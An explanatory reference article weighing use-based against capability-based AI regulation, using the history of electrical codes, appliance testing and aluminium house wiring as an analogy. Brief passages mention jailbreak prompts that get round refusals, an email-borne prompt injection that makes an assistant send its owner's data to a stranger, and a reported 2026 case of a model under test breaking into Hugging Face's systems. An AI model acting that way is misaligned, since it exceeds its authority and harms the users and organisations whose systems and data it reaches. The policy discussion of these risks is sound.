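# Limits of regulating AI by use case rather than by model capability

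## Regulating uses or regulating models: the two approaches

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate uses of AI or the models themselves. If it regulates a use, such as screening job applicants or advising patients, whoever puts AI to that use must meet certain requirements. If it regulates the model, which is the trained system underneath the product, the company that trained it must meet requirements regardless of what other people later do with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat this choice as central to policy on the most advanced AI.

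Many people think regulating the uses of AI is enough. They often compare AI with electricity, which governments regulate through safety rules for things like toasters and house wiring rather than through a general law. The view has persisted through several years of fast progress in AI. Lorica (2026) still starts from it in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, a review of proposals published on the eve of the US midterm elections, and prefers to govern AI applications sector by sector under existing law. Meanwhile, legislators have worked on both rules on uses and rules on models. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) criticize the media for calling all of this "AI legislation", although the bills deal with things as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue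 AI.

### From one model to many products

Until recently, most AI systems did one job. A bank that wanted to predict which borrowers would repay their loans, for example, trained a system on records of past borrowers and whether they had repaid. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call such systems task-specific in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The developer often built the system with the customer, so both knew from the start what it was for and roughly what could go wrong.

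A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Developers train a language model to predict missing or following words in a large body of text. In the process, the model builds an internal representation of language that can be used for tasks it was not trained to do. The same base model can draft legal documents, write children's stories, debug code and help a lender decide on a mortgage.

The developer is the company that trains the model. It may sell access over the internet while keeping the model on computers it controls, which lets it monitor traffic and cut off customers. Or it may publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Such a model is called open-weight. A product builder then writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to databases and other software, and adds an interface. Some builders also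 fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own field. The deployer is the organisation that puts the finished product into use, such as a hospital or an employer, and the user is the person at the keyboard.

One company can hold several of these positions, as OpenAI does by training its GPT models and running ChatGPT. A user can also bypass most of them by downloading an open-weight model, with no product builder or deployer involved.

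Legislators can intervene at any of these points and at a few more. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, platforms (online marketplaces, social networks) and end users. They observe that rules are generally less precise the further upstream they apply. A limit on what a model can do restricts everyone, including people with good reasons to use that capability. A rule for deployers can forbid one use and allow others, but then somebody has to monitor individual uses, which is hard at scale.

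With the chain in view, the two kinds of rule are easy to define. A use-level rule is a legal duty that depends on what someone uses an AI system for. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring and another that bans AI therapy chatbots, and neither depends on which model is inside. A model-level rule is a legal duty that depends on a model's capability, meaning what the model can do if someone tries to get it to, whether or not anyone has. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators have often used a stand-in, usually the amount of computation that went into training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, worked this way. (Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a third option, entity-based rules, under which the duty depends on features of the developing company such as its research spending.)

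In practice, the boundary between the two approaches is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) confines the word "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture, and warns that when a law doesn't clearly separate models from systems, some duties fall on the wrong party and others on nobody. AI agents make the problem worse because different companies add the tools, memory and other layers around the model.

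The line between use and conduct is also blurred. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, separates laws about particular uses of AI from laws about conduct that apply with or without AI, on the principle that "fraud is fraud". The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. In May 2024 an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his face and asked the company's new model, GPT-4o, how he was feeling, and it guessed. A colleague may lawfully make the same guess, and Ball sees no reason to treat the software differently. Many people who say "regulate use" really want laws on conduct. The distinction matters a good deal for how much such laws cost but less for which harms they can control, since either way the duty falls on someone at the point of use.

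### One model, three uses

Suppose a software company builds a CV screener on a developer's language model and sells it to an employer. If the screener rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, the cause may lie in the model, the software company's instructions, the mix of applicants or the employer's cut-off score. A regulator doesn't have to determine which. The employer is identifiable, keeps records and is already subject to discrimination law, so the regulator can set a limit on the disparity and check real decisions against it. Curl and Rozenshtein regard this as the main attraction of rules at the application stage, where the setting is concrete, the harm is measurable and, in the United States, agencies with the relevant expertise already exist.

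A health company builds a medical chatbot on the same model. Again, there is an identifiable business and plenty of existing law. Tech Policy Press points to HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still constrains how AI tools handle patient data. Blame is harder to place, though, if the chatbot produces a plausible falsehood and a patient acts on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medicine, the health company could have added warnings, and the patient could have checked. Tort lawyers would look for whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and Curl and Rozenshtein concede that reasonable people will disagree about who that is.

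Fine-tuning also makes liability harder to assign. Under one US doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component was defective, the integration made it defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the larger product. Wang and colleagues note that this assumes the component can still be distinguished from the product. Fine-tuning changes the model internally, so a court would have to reconstruct who changed what.

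The third customer opens an account under a false name and asks the model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. This time there is no product builder or deploying organisation. Hacking is already a crime, so the law covers this use, but it is difficult to apply. The attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and any prosecution would come after the hospital has lost its systems.

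A model-level rule would apply earlier. It might require the developer to test before release how well the model can break into networks, and to add safeguards or withhold the model if it is too capable. The same test would provide almost no evidence of whether the CV screener is fair to women.

### The case for rules on use

That last point is central to the argument for use-level rules. According to Wang and colleagues, a general-purpose model's uses share no purpose, so a rule aimed at the model can only refer to technical properties, such as its size or training computation, which don't correspond to any particular harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

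General-purpose models are also harder to test than task-specific systems. With a task-specific system, an evaluator can hold back some records with known outcomes and measure how often the system gets them right. The test has a clear target, covers the kind of input the system will receive, and can be repeated by another evaluator. With a general-purpose model, evaluators use sets of benchmark questions, which often differ greatly from the work people give the model, and the results change with the wording of the prompt and with later fine-tuning. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that anyone certifying a model before release would have to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous checks in real use instead, similar to the rules for driving or practising medicine.

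Rules on technology also invite evasion. European law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues recount that these methods escape the law's definition and may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule about the result would have covered both techniques.

Another argument for regulating uses is that it is fairer to the toolmaker. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, likens a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody does harm with it. He would regulate applications instead, especially where a failure could do the most damage, as in hospitals, courts or power networks. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares models to hammers, arguing that the law punishes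 someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no separate regime for how hammers are made. As a precedent from computing, Perault cites the protocols that carry web pages and email. US lawmakers put no obligations on the protocols and held people and companies responsible for how they used them. A 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, takes the same position.

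The hammer comparison is weaker for tools that add more to what an attacker could already do. A hammer gives an attacker little that a brick would not. A model that lets an amateur do what previously took a trained team adds much more, and governments control some tools of that kind before anyone misuses them. Wang and colleagues give the example of nuclear materials.

Perault also argues that rules on development would hand the market to incumbents, because large companies can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance and startups can't. This seems the weakest of the general objections to model-level rules, because its force depends on which models a rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing a frontier system, one of the most capable of its time, at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count five to ten US firms that do it. A rule confined to those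 firms would not apply directly to most startups, though it could still hurt them if it discouraged the release of open-weight models that they build on, which was a large part of Howard's worry. Use-level rules are also expensive for every business that adopts AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think they are often the heavier burden, citing the EU AI Act and the state bills that followed it.

Some of these advocates have money at stake. Perault works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which counts AI founders among the people it speaks for. Howard runs an AI research company, Answer.AI, though he wrote in a personal capacity. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look at what the same people accept in a full programme. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* begins by proposing to punish harmful uses. It then makes two proposals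 about models, suggesting that a federal office test AI for its usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and its ability to evade human control, and that developers of the more powerful base models publish a short list of facts about them.

### The case for rules on models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the opposing case. Its 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this side has interests at stake too. Such companies would have to obey the rules, but could also afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. The paper accepts that sector-by-sector rules are valuable but argues, for three reasons, that they miss some very severe risks, such as those from models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks.

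Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computation, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Some researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. Developers cannot test for every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to make it better at solving problems. Access to a search engine or a calculator can also extend what a model can do without any change to the model itself. A legislator who regulates only the known users in a list of risky sectors may therefore miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

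Misuse of a released model is also hard to prevent. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email so that an AI assistant that reads it sends the owner's data to a stranger. Often the request itself gives no reason to refuse, because the harm depends on context the developer never sees. A model that can write a company's internal newsletter can also write propaganda. Advocates of use-level rules base their case on this dependence on context, which is an equally strong argument against safeguards inside the model.

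The third reason is that capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost very little, so many more people could misuse such a model than build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Later work found that such imitations fall short of the original, but the episode shows how quickly some capabilities can spread. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, criminals and hostile governments can use it, and they are the least likely to obey rules about its use.

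Much of this was a forecast in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities as severe as those they had in mind. It has since become less hypothetical, at least for hacking. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The spread of models is also a problem for model-level rules, however, because copies cross borders easily and a duty on Californian or European developers does not bind developers elsewhere.

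Both camps accept that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do. The Fortune piece concludes that certifying models is hopeless. Jeremie Harris drew the opposite conclusion in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He argued that because nobody can count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, regulating them one by one is a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks.

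The qualification at the end of Harris's remark is important, and Wang and colleagues, on the other side, make a similar one. They allow rules aimed at the technology itself as a last resort, on three conditions: a rule on applications and consequences is demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of regulating the technology outweigh the harm. They give AI-assisted bioweapons as a possible case. Few of the serious participants, then, want only one kind of rule. They disagree about which harms each kind should cover.

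### Five conditions for a use-level rule

That requires a way to sort harms. The test below is original to this reference, though it draws on the arguments of both camps. A use-level rule can control a harm if five conditions hold.

1. Legislators can name the use in advance. "Screening job applicants" fits into a statute, while the full range of things people do with a general chatbot does not.
2. Someone answerable stands at the point of use, and the law can reach them. A regulator can fine an employer in its own city but has little hold over an anonymous attacker in another country.
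3. The purpose separates harmful use from harmless use. Cloning a stranger's voice to trick their bank is fraud on its face, whereas a request to find the flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief.
4. The harm does not arise before the point of use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still under test, and by LawAI's reading the EU's duty to report serious incidents, as written for AI systems in use, would not have covered the break-in.
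5. The harm is visible one use at a time. A hospital can find its chatbot's bad advice in its own records, but a security flaw that hundreds of products inherit from one model may look like an isolated fault in each.

"One use" in the fifth condition means one organisation's deployment rather than a single decision. Bias in hiring seldom shows in a single rejection, but it does show in an employer's figures for the year, which is enough to meet the condition. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. An attacker who rents access to a model under a false name is hard to reach, but the developer that sells the access can see the requests and close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer can do neither.

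A harm that fails the test doesn't always call for a model-level rule. The developer may be unable to measure the relevant capability. The danger may also lie less in the model than in the software around it and the computing power behind it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan think is increasingly the case. Sometimes it is best to regulate something outside the AI industry. Someone who gets a pathogen's design from a model still needs biological materials and a laboratory, and a government can control the sale of those materials whichever model the design came from.

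## How electrical hazards were divided between power companies, wiring codes and appliance testing

The American political writer Michael Lind makes the electricity argument at length in his essay *How should AI be regulated?* (The Spectator, 2025). He writes that industrial countries never put an "economy-wide electricity code" above their separate rules for housing and toasters, although electricity was dangerous. He imagines a Department of Electricity, founded in 1900 and responsible for everything with a battery, motor or wire, and thinks the job's complexity would have doomed it. He concludes that a single agency for all uses of AI would be a mistake, and that governments should update the rules for each industry instead.

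Lind is not against regulation in general. He thinks Congress was wrong to give internet sellers tax advantages in 1998 and officials were wrong to let Uber ignore taxi-licensing laws. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in 2023, comparing caps on the size of AI models to caps on the number of transistors in electronics. Electricity is the better test of the idea because it killed people and burned buildings from the start, and governments and insurers had to decide whom to make responsible.

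### Insurers write the first rules

Voltage is the pressure that drives electricity through a wire, and current, measured in amperes, is the amount that flows. A high voltage can push a deadly current through a person. A wire that carries too much current heats up and can set fire to a building. Fire insurers, who had to pay for the burned buildings, were the first to act.

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured the city's association of fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes the letter and counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) may be giving the same figure when it says that one group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered.

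The insurers' five rules of October 1881, preserved as the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*, dealt almost entirely with the customer's building. Wires had to have 50% more conductivity than the lamps required, a double coat of insulation, and fixed distances from each other and from metal. Arc lamps, which make light with a discharge between two carbon rods, needed glass globes to catch the sparks. Buildings supplied with power from outside needed a shut-off where it entered. Anyone who wanted electric light had to send the board a three-foot sample of the wire, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry, and leave the wiring where surveyors could inspect it. The board was soon approving installations routinely. In *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*, from May 1883, Edison asked for a copy of the board's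 form for approving a company's wiring.

In June 1882 Britain's Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published its own rules for electric lighting, *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*. The Society told installers to match the thickness of each wire to its current and to fit fuses, strips of soft metal that melt and break the circuit when too much current flows. Nobody indoors was to be exposed to more than 60 volts of alternating current, and no two points in a room were to differ by more than 200 volts. These voltage limits were the same for every type of lamp. In the same year Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act, which let the Board of Trade, a government department, make safety regulations for the companies that supplied the power.

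### Deaths under the wires

The New York insurers' rules did not protect people in the street. By the late 1880s the city's poles carried a tangle of telegraph, telephone, burglar-alarm and lighting wires, and some of the street lamps ran on thousands of volts. The city passed ordinances to bury the wires, but according to the City University of New York, businessmen such as Jay Gould, head of the telegraph company Western Union, won injunctions against the ordinances.

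On October 11, 1889, a Western Union lineman named John Feeks was working on telegraph wires that should have carried only low voltage. He grabbed one that was touching a high-voltage lighting line many blocks away, and died in front of a lunchtime crowd of thousands. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) recounts that the mayor ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, and three days after the accident much of Manhattan went dark. The companies won an injunction to protect their lines but lost in court that December. Workers then cut the lines down, and many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter because the city had built few of the underground conduits meant to replace them.

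Feeks wasn't using electric light, so no rule for its users would have saved him. In terms of the five conditions, the harm arose before the point of use. The city's remedy applied to the lines, regardless of what customers did with the power.

In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published the next month, Edison argued that burying the wires was the wrong answer. Insulation decays, he said, so buried high-voltage wires would eventually leak current into telephone lines and low-voltage circuits, which would carry the danger indoors. He thought the only true remedy was "the regulation of electrical pressures". He proposed a ceiling of 600 or 700 volts for direct current, which flows in one direction. For alternating current, which reverses many times a second, he could not name a safe voltage and would have preferred a ban. He cited steam boilers as a precedent, since New York limited their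 pressure and sent inspectors to check it. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported that the president of the Board of Health also wanted an ordinance to control the strength of the current.

Edison had a commercial motive, because his companies sold low-voltage direct current and his rival George Westinghouse sold high-voltage alternating current. Harold Brown, an engineer who experimented in Edison's laboratory and received money from Edison's company, had already campaigned for a limit of 300 volts on alternating current. Ohio and Virginia came close to passing legislation.

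Such a limit on voltage would have been expensive. The power a line delivers is roughly its voltage multiplied by its current, so at a tenth of the voltage it needs ten times the current to deliver the same power, and much more copper to carry it. Edison acknowledged the extra copper but thought companies should pay for it. The transformer was a cheaper solution. It let engineers send power at high voltage and reduce the voltage near the customer. Westinghouse could reply that his system delivered a lower voltage inside the house than Edison's did. A general cap at Edison's level would have ruled out the long-distance grid that followed.

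A voltage limit would also have addressed only part of the hazard. It makes shocks less dangerous, but preventing fires also requires control of the current. Edison described an accident near Wall Street in which two of his company's underground conductors touched. At only 110 volts, the current melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above.

### One code and one laboratory

The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 in Chicago had a Palace of Electricity lit by more than 100,000 bulbs, and its jute façade kept catching fire. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, was brought in to help find a remedy. He went on to open a small testing laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Brady, in *129 Years*, dates Merrill's first test report to March 24, 1894.

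Merrill's work filled a gap in the wiring rules. An inspector could see whether a switch was in the right place but not whether it would overheat after a year of use. A laboratory could test a sample for this and publish the result for every inspector. A published statement that a product meets a safety standard is called a listing. By 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* had a supplement of approved fittings, which advised wiremen against using any others.

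By 1896 the United States had five incompatible codes for electrical wiring, which made it hard to sell equipment or train electricians nationally. Insurers and electrical companies had tried to unify the rules in 1890 by setting up a joint bureau. The bureau produced a code, but its president never called another meeting, and the electrical companies lost their say in revisions. In March 1896 the two sides tried again at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, joined by architects, fire engineers and the telegraph and telephone companies. According to the minutes, C. H. Wilmerding, who spoke for the power stations, complained that rule changes often forced them to throw out large stocks of material.

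The committee combined what it considered the best parts of the five codes with German and English requirements, and sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which covered more of the electricity supply system than the wiring code does today. Its first rules were for generating stations, which had to have a competent person on duty wherever generators were running and a fuse on every lead from the common type of generator. The next rules covered outdoor lines. Rules for the inside of buildings came last, and many of them were grouped by voltage, with stricter precautions at higher voltages.

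Power companies later got their own code. Around 1914 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, issued *Safety Rules to be Observed*, which covered the operation and maintenance of electrical equipment and lines. It was a forerunner of the National Electrical Safety Code, which now governs utilities' lines and substations. The similarly named National Electrical Code governs wiring on the customer's side.

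### From the power line to the toaster

The two codes meet at the service point, where the utility's equipment connects to the building's wiring. In many American houses, this is at the wall or roof, where the wires from the street join the customer's.

The utility is responsible up to the service point. It sends power along the street at several thousand volts, and a transformer near the house reduces this to 120 volts for ordinary outlets and 240 for large appliances. US utilities normally aim to keep the 120-volt supply within 5%, between 114 and 126 volts. They also keep the frequency of the current very close to 60 cycles per second. The utility doesn't need to know what the customer plugs in, but it must supply enough power for the total.

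A panel past the service point holds circuit breakers, which are switches that open automatically when too much current flows. One breaker might supply an older kitchen through 14-gauge copper wire, which is about 1.6 millimetres thick. The wiring code normally limits the breaker for this wire to 15 amperes. A 1,200-watt toaster draws 10 amperes at 120 volts, so the circuit can carry it easily.

Someone then plugs in a 1,500-watt kettle, which draws another 12.5 amperes and brings the total to 22.5 amperes, 50% over the limit. The heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the wire produces 1.5² = 2.25 times as much heat as it would at 15 amperes, until the breaker trips and the wire cools. Neither appliance is faulty, and a product standard for toasters or kettles could not forbid people from using both at once.

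This protection depends on the breaker or fuse matching the wire. For decades American fuses screwed into a common socket, and a householder whose 15-ampere fuse kept blowing could replace it with a 30-ampere one, which would allow four times the heat in the wire. Others bridged the socket with a penny. Dini (2006), in *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.*, reports that the 1940 code required new installations to use fuse holders that would not accept a fuse of too high a rating and that a penny could not bridge. This moved the duty to manufacturers and electricians, whom an inspector could check, whereas a warning would have relied on the behaviour of millions of householders.

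The breaker does little to prevent electric shock. A tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill, and a 15-ampere breaker will not react to it. The first protection is the toaster's insulation, which keeps the live parts away from the metal case. Before listing the design, a laboratory tests this insulation and checks that the toaster doesn't overheat in normal use. Modern wiring codes also require kitchen outlets to have a device that compares the current going out with the current coming back. It cuts the power if they differ by a few thousandths of an ampere, because the missing current may be flowing through somebody's body.

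The laboratory's result also depends on the utility supplying the expected voltage. A 1,200-watt toaster has a resistance of 12 ohms, so at 120 volts it draws 10 amperes. If a fault in the supply doubled the voltage, it would draw 20 amperes and give off 4,800 watts, four times the heat it was designed for. The breaker would probably trip, but perhaps not before the toaster was damaged. A product standard can concentrate on the toaster because the utility has a duty to control the supply voltage.

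### Power-limited circuits

Limiting power at the source can allow much looser rules downstream, as it does for doorbells and thermostats. These devices usually run on what the National Electrical Code calls a Class 2 circuit, in which a small transformer takes power from the ordinary wiring and supplies it at a low voltage, often 24 volts. The transformer is designed to deliver only limited power, typically no more than about 100 watts (about 4 amperes at 24 volts), even if someone connects its two output wires directly together.

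With so little power available, a wiring fault is unlikely to start a fire, and touching the wires in dry conditions is unlikely to hurt anyone. The code therefore lets installers use thin cable and, in most places, run it without the metal pipes or junction boxes that ordinary wiring may need. The same rules cover thermostats, many security cameras and some LED lighting. These rules depend on the maximum power the source can deliver, and hardly at all on what the circuit is for.

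Installers must still keep Class 2 wires strictly separate from ordinary power wires. Contact between the two, the kind of fault that killed Feeks, could put 120 volts on a cable that was safe only because of the limit.

The Class 2 limit is the electrical rule closest to regulating a model by its capability. It limits what the source can do and, in return, loosens the requirements on everyone downstream. Edison's proposal had the same logic but would have set one limit for the whole system. The Class 2 limit applies only to circuits whose owners choose it, so a customer who needs to run an oven can use an ordinary circuit and accept its stricter rules.

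### Enforcement, and why it worked

The National Electrical Code is a private document, and for the first decades it was enforced mostly by insurers. They could offer lower premiums for buildings that followed the rules and used approved products, and most inspectors worked for them, since government inspectors were rare. Cities and states later adopted the code into law. Today a local inspector typically checks new wiring before the walls are closed and again when the job is done, and in many places the utility will not connect a new building until it passes inspection.

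Listing became nearly compulsory in a similar way. No general federal law requires a household toaster to carry a laboratory's mark, but large retailers often insist on one, and local laws can require it for particular products. In 2023, after safety problems with battery-powered vehicles, the New York City Council required powered mobility devices sold or rented in the city to be certified to UL standards.

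These arrangements worked largely because of the nature of electricity. A kilowatt-hour does the same thing in Boston as in Chicago, and it gains no new abilities from one year to the next. The main hazards inside a building, shock and fire, were obvious within a few years, and the physics that causes them is stable. Inspectors can also check compliance physically by reading the gauge of a wire, testing its insulation with a meter and seeing whether a breaker is too large. When experience showed that a rule was inadequate, the committee revised it. For example, Dini traces the outlet-spacing rule from a recommendation in 1933 to the present requirement, dating from 1959, that no point along a wall be more than six feet from an outlet.

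A toaster therefore meets all five conditions for a use-level rule. Legislators can name it, regulators can act against its manufacturer and seller, tests can distinguish dangerous designs from safe ones, the harm occurs in the kitchen, and a single burned toaster can reveal the fault. This divided system of electrical regulation has worked less well for connections between separately approved parts and for failures that spread across the grid.

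### How well the electricity argument holds up

Lind is right that the United States never had a Department of Electricity and that separate rules for houses and appliances provided much of the protection, but he leaves out the regulation of power companies. New York was regulating the lines themselves by 1889, and power companies today have to follow a safety code that applies regardless of how the current is used. The rules on uses existed alongside rules on the source and depended on them.

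Switzerland is a more direct counterexample. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz betreffend die elektrischen Schwach- und Starkstromanlagen* (1902), the country's electricity act, put the construction and operation of electrical installations under federal supervision. It classes an installation as weak-current if it normally carries no current dangerous to people or property, and as strong-current if it may carry one. The act covers every strong-current installation, whatever its purpose, and in its present form it defines house wiring partly by a maximum voltage that the government sets. It leaves the detail to separate ordinances, including later ones on house wiring and household appliances. In that respect it differs from Lind's imaginary department, but it is close to the economy-wide code that he says industrial countries avoided. Its complexity did not doom it, since the Swiss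 Federal Office of Energy's *Electricity* still lists the act as current law.

Some evidence supports Lind on the drawbacks of such rules. One speaker at the 1896 conference, whom Earley quotes, complained that the Board of Trade's overly conservative rules had caused London's electrical business to stagnate. The speaker's industry had an interest in lighter rules, but the danger was real. In Edison's campaign, a company with a product to protect asked the government for a limit at the source that would have blocked a better technology.

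Lind offers nuclear power as a further warning. In 1946 the United States put all military and civilian uses of atomic energy under a single Atomic Energy Commission, and he reports that many analysts blame this centralisation for the slow licensing of reactors. He also lists other causes, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of having one agency. He doesn't discuss why Congress treated uranium differently from electricity. The same material could power a city or destroy one, and punishing misuse afterwards would have been an inadequate remedy. Whether any AI model resembles uranium in this respect depends on that model's capabilities and can't be determined from the history of electrical appliances.

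The history also doesn't prove that model-level rules would work. Engineers can easily measure voltage and know roughly what each level does to a wire or a human body, but no instrument measures how much harm a language model could do. The utility's duty also differs in kind from most proposed duties on AI developers, because it is mainly to keep the supply within known limits. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often has no equivalent assurance, since the developer may change the model after the company has tested its product. The electrical system could leave so much to wiring codes and appliance testing partly because the supply was predictable.

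## Aluminium house wiring: approved parts that failed together

In the late 1960s, outlets began to overheat in new American houses wired with aluminium instead of copper, although the testing laboratory UL had approved both the outlets and the wire. The aluminium was in the branch circuits, which run from the electrical panel to the outlets, switches and lights.

The National Electrical Code recognised aluminium conductors in 1901, and UL first listed them in 1946, according to *Hazard Assessment of Aluminum Electrical Wiring in Residential Use* (Bunten, Donaldson and McDowell, 1974). Builders used aluminium mainly in thick cables until copper became scarce and expensive in the mid-1960s. Manufacturers made about 23 million metres of aluminium cable in sizes used for house wiring in the six years to 1965, and 235 million metres in 1971 alone.

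Nobody recorded how many homes received aluminium wiring. Bunten and colleagues divided the cable produced through 1971 by the amount a typical home needs and estimated 1.45 to 2 million homes, depending on the assumed home size. *May Is National Electrical Safety Month*, a release from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives 2 million for 1965 to 1973.

An electrician could use approved parts, follow the wiring code and still make an aluminium connection that would fail. UL tested the wire, outlets and switches, and until 1966 it considered nearly all the outlets and switches suitable for either aluminium or copper wire. From that year it accepted ordinary screw terminals for aluminium and required other types to carry an "AL-CU" mark. The wiring code allowed aluminium wire to carry 84% of the current allowed for copper wire of the same size.

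One reason is that outlet makers had replaced brass screws with plated steel because of the same copper price that led builders to use aluminium wire. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research laboratory, later found that zinc-plated steel, the usual choice, was a poor match for aluminium.

The tests also assumed careful work. The National Bureau of Standards' *Aluminum Branch Circuit Wiring in Residences* (1975) summarises hearings the CPSC held in spring 1974. Baron Whitaker of UL testified that aluminium wire had passed an overload test in 1965, and that UL's original requirements called for 20 inch-pounds of torque, or turning force, on the screw. The chief electrical inspector of Huntington Beach, California, said electricians didn't use torque screwdrivers and that he had never seen one. Apprentices' training material contained nothing specific about aluminium until 1971.

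### How a connection overheats

Aluminium oxidises readily in air, and the oxide is a hard, brittle insulator. Tightening a screw onto the wire cracks the oxide, so current can flow where bare metal touches bare metal. The connection stays good only while the screw keeps pressing firmly on the wire.

The pressure can fall because aluminium creeps, or slowly deforms under a steady force. William Abbott of Battelle testified that the older wire lost 60 to 70% of the force under the screw in two to three years. Copper and the newer aluminium alloys lost at most 25 to 30% in five to ten years. Aluminium also expands about twice as much as steel when it warms. The hot wire under a steel screw can only spread sideways, and when it cools it no longer fills the space. Fresh oxide then forms in the gap and raises the resistance, so the next heavy electrical load heats the connection more than the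 last one.

Researchers disagreed about which step mattered most. Jacob Rabinow of the Bureau thought that creep was the most likely cause, and that the change from cold winters to summers with an air conditioner running made it worse. Abbott found no correlation between creep and failure, and blamed tiny rubbing movements that build up oxide.

The heat produced in a connection, in watts, is the square of the current multiplied by the resistance. The Bureau alternately heated and cooled 32 connections with streams of air. After more than 9,000 cycles, three had essentially failed, and the worst had gone from 0.98 to 3.7 milliohms (thousandths of an ohm). At the usual household limit of 15 amperes, the heat in that connection would rise from

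15² × 0.00098 = 0.22 watts

to

15² × 0.0037 = 0.83 watts.

That is nearly four times as much, but still too little to be dangerous. At the 40 amperes laboratories used to speed up their tests, the power would be 5.9 watts, and the Bureau had no doubt that the connection would overheat.

In a house, the decay can continue for years. Suppose the resistance of a connection reaches 0.1 ohms. A load that draws 15 amperes at 120 volts has a resistance of 8 ohms, so the bad connection raises the total to 8.1 ohms and lowers the current slightly, to 14.8 amperes. The connection now gives off 14.8² × 0.1, or about 22 watts of heat, as much as a small soldering iron, at a single screw inside a wall. The circuit breaker doesn't trip because the current is within its limit, and the appliance works almost normally because the connection takes only 1.5 of the 120 volts.

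Aluminium was only part of the problem. Bureau staff found that a loose connection under a steel screw could glow red-hot at 10 to 15 amperes even with copper wire, but one under a brass screw did not.

### The evidence of danger

UL was receiving complaints by 1968. The next year it ran a survey with an association of electrical manufacturers, which produced an often-repeated ratio of seven aluminium failures for every copper one. Bunten and colleagues showed the figure was worthless. Only 13.5% of the 11,500 inspectors and contractors had replied, and according to the survey report, some might not have understood the questions. Bunten and colleagues also looked into a report of 100 fires in Prince George's County, Maryland. The county's inspector had records of 11 incidents over 18 months, seven of them fires, and had extrapolated to ten years.

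Local officials gave more striking evidence, though it was no more systematic. In three years the fire department of Fountain Valley, California, had 27 trouble calls about branch circuits. Twenty-six involved aluminium, although an official estimated that over 80% of the homes had copper. That is roughly 100 times as many calls per aluminium-wired home, but the true ratio could be very different because only one call involved copper. Fairfax County, Virginia, in the same area as Prince George's, reported no more trouble with aluminium than with copper. Its inspector credited strict workmanship requirements and extra inspections. Bunten and colleagues concluded that the data could not establish whether aluminium wiring was a significant hazard.

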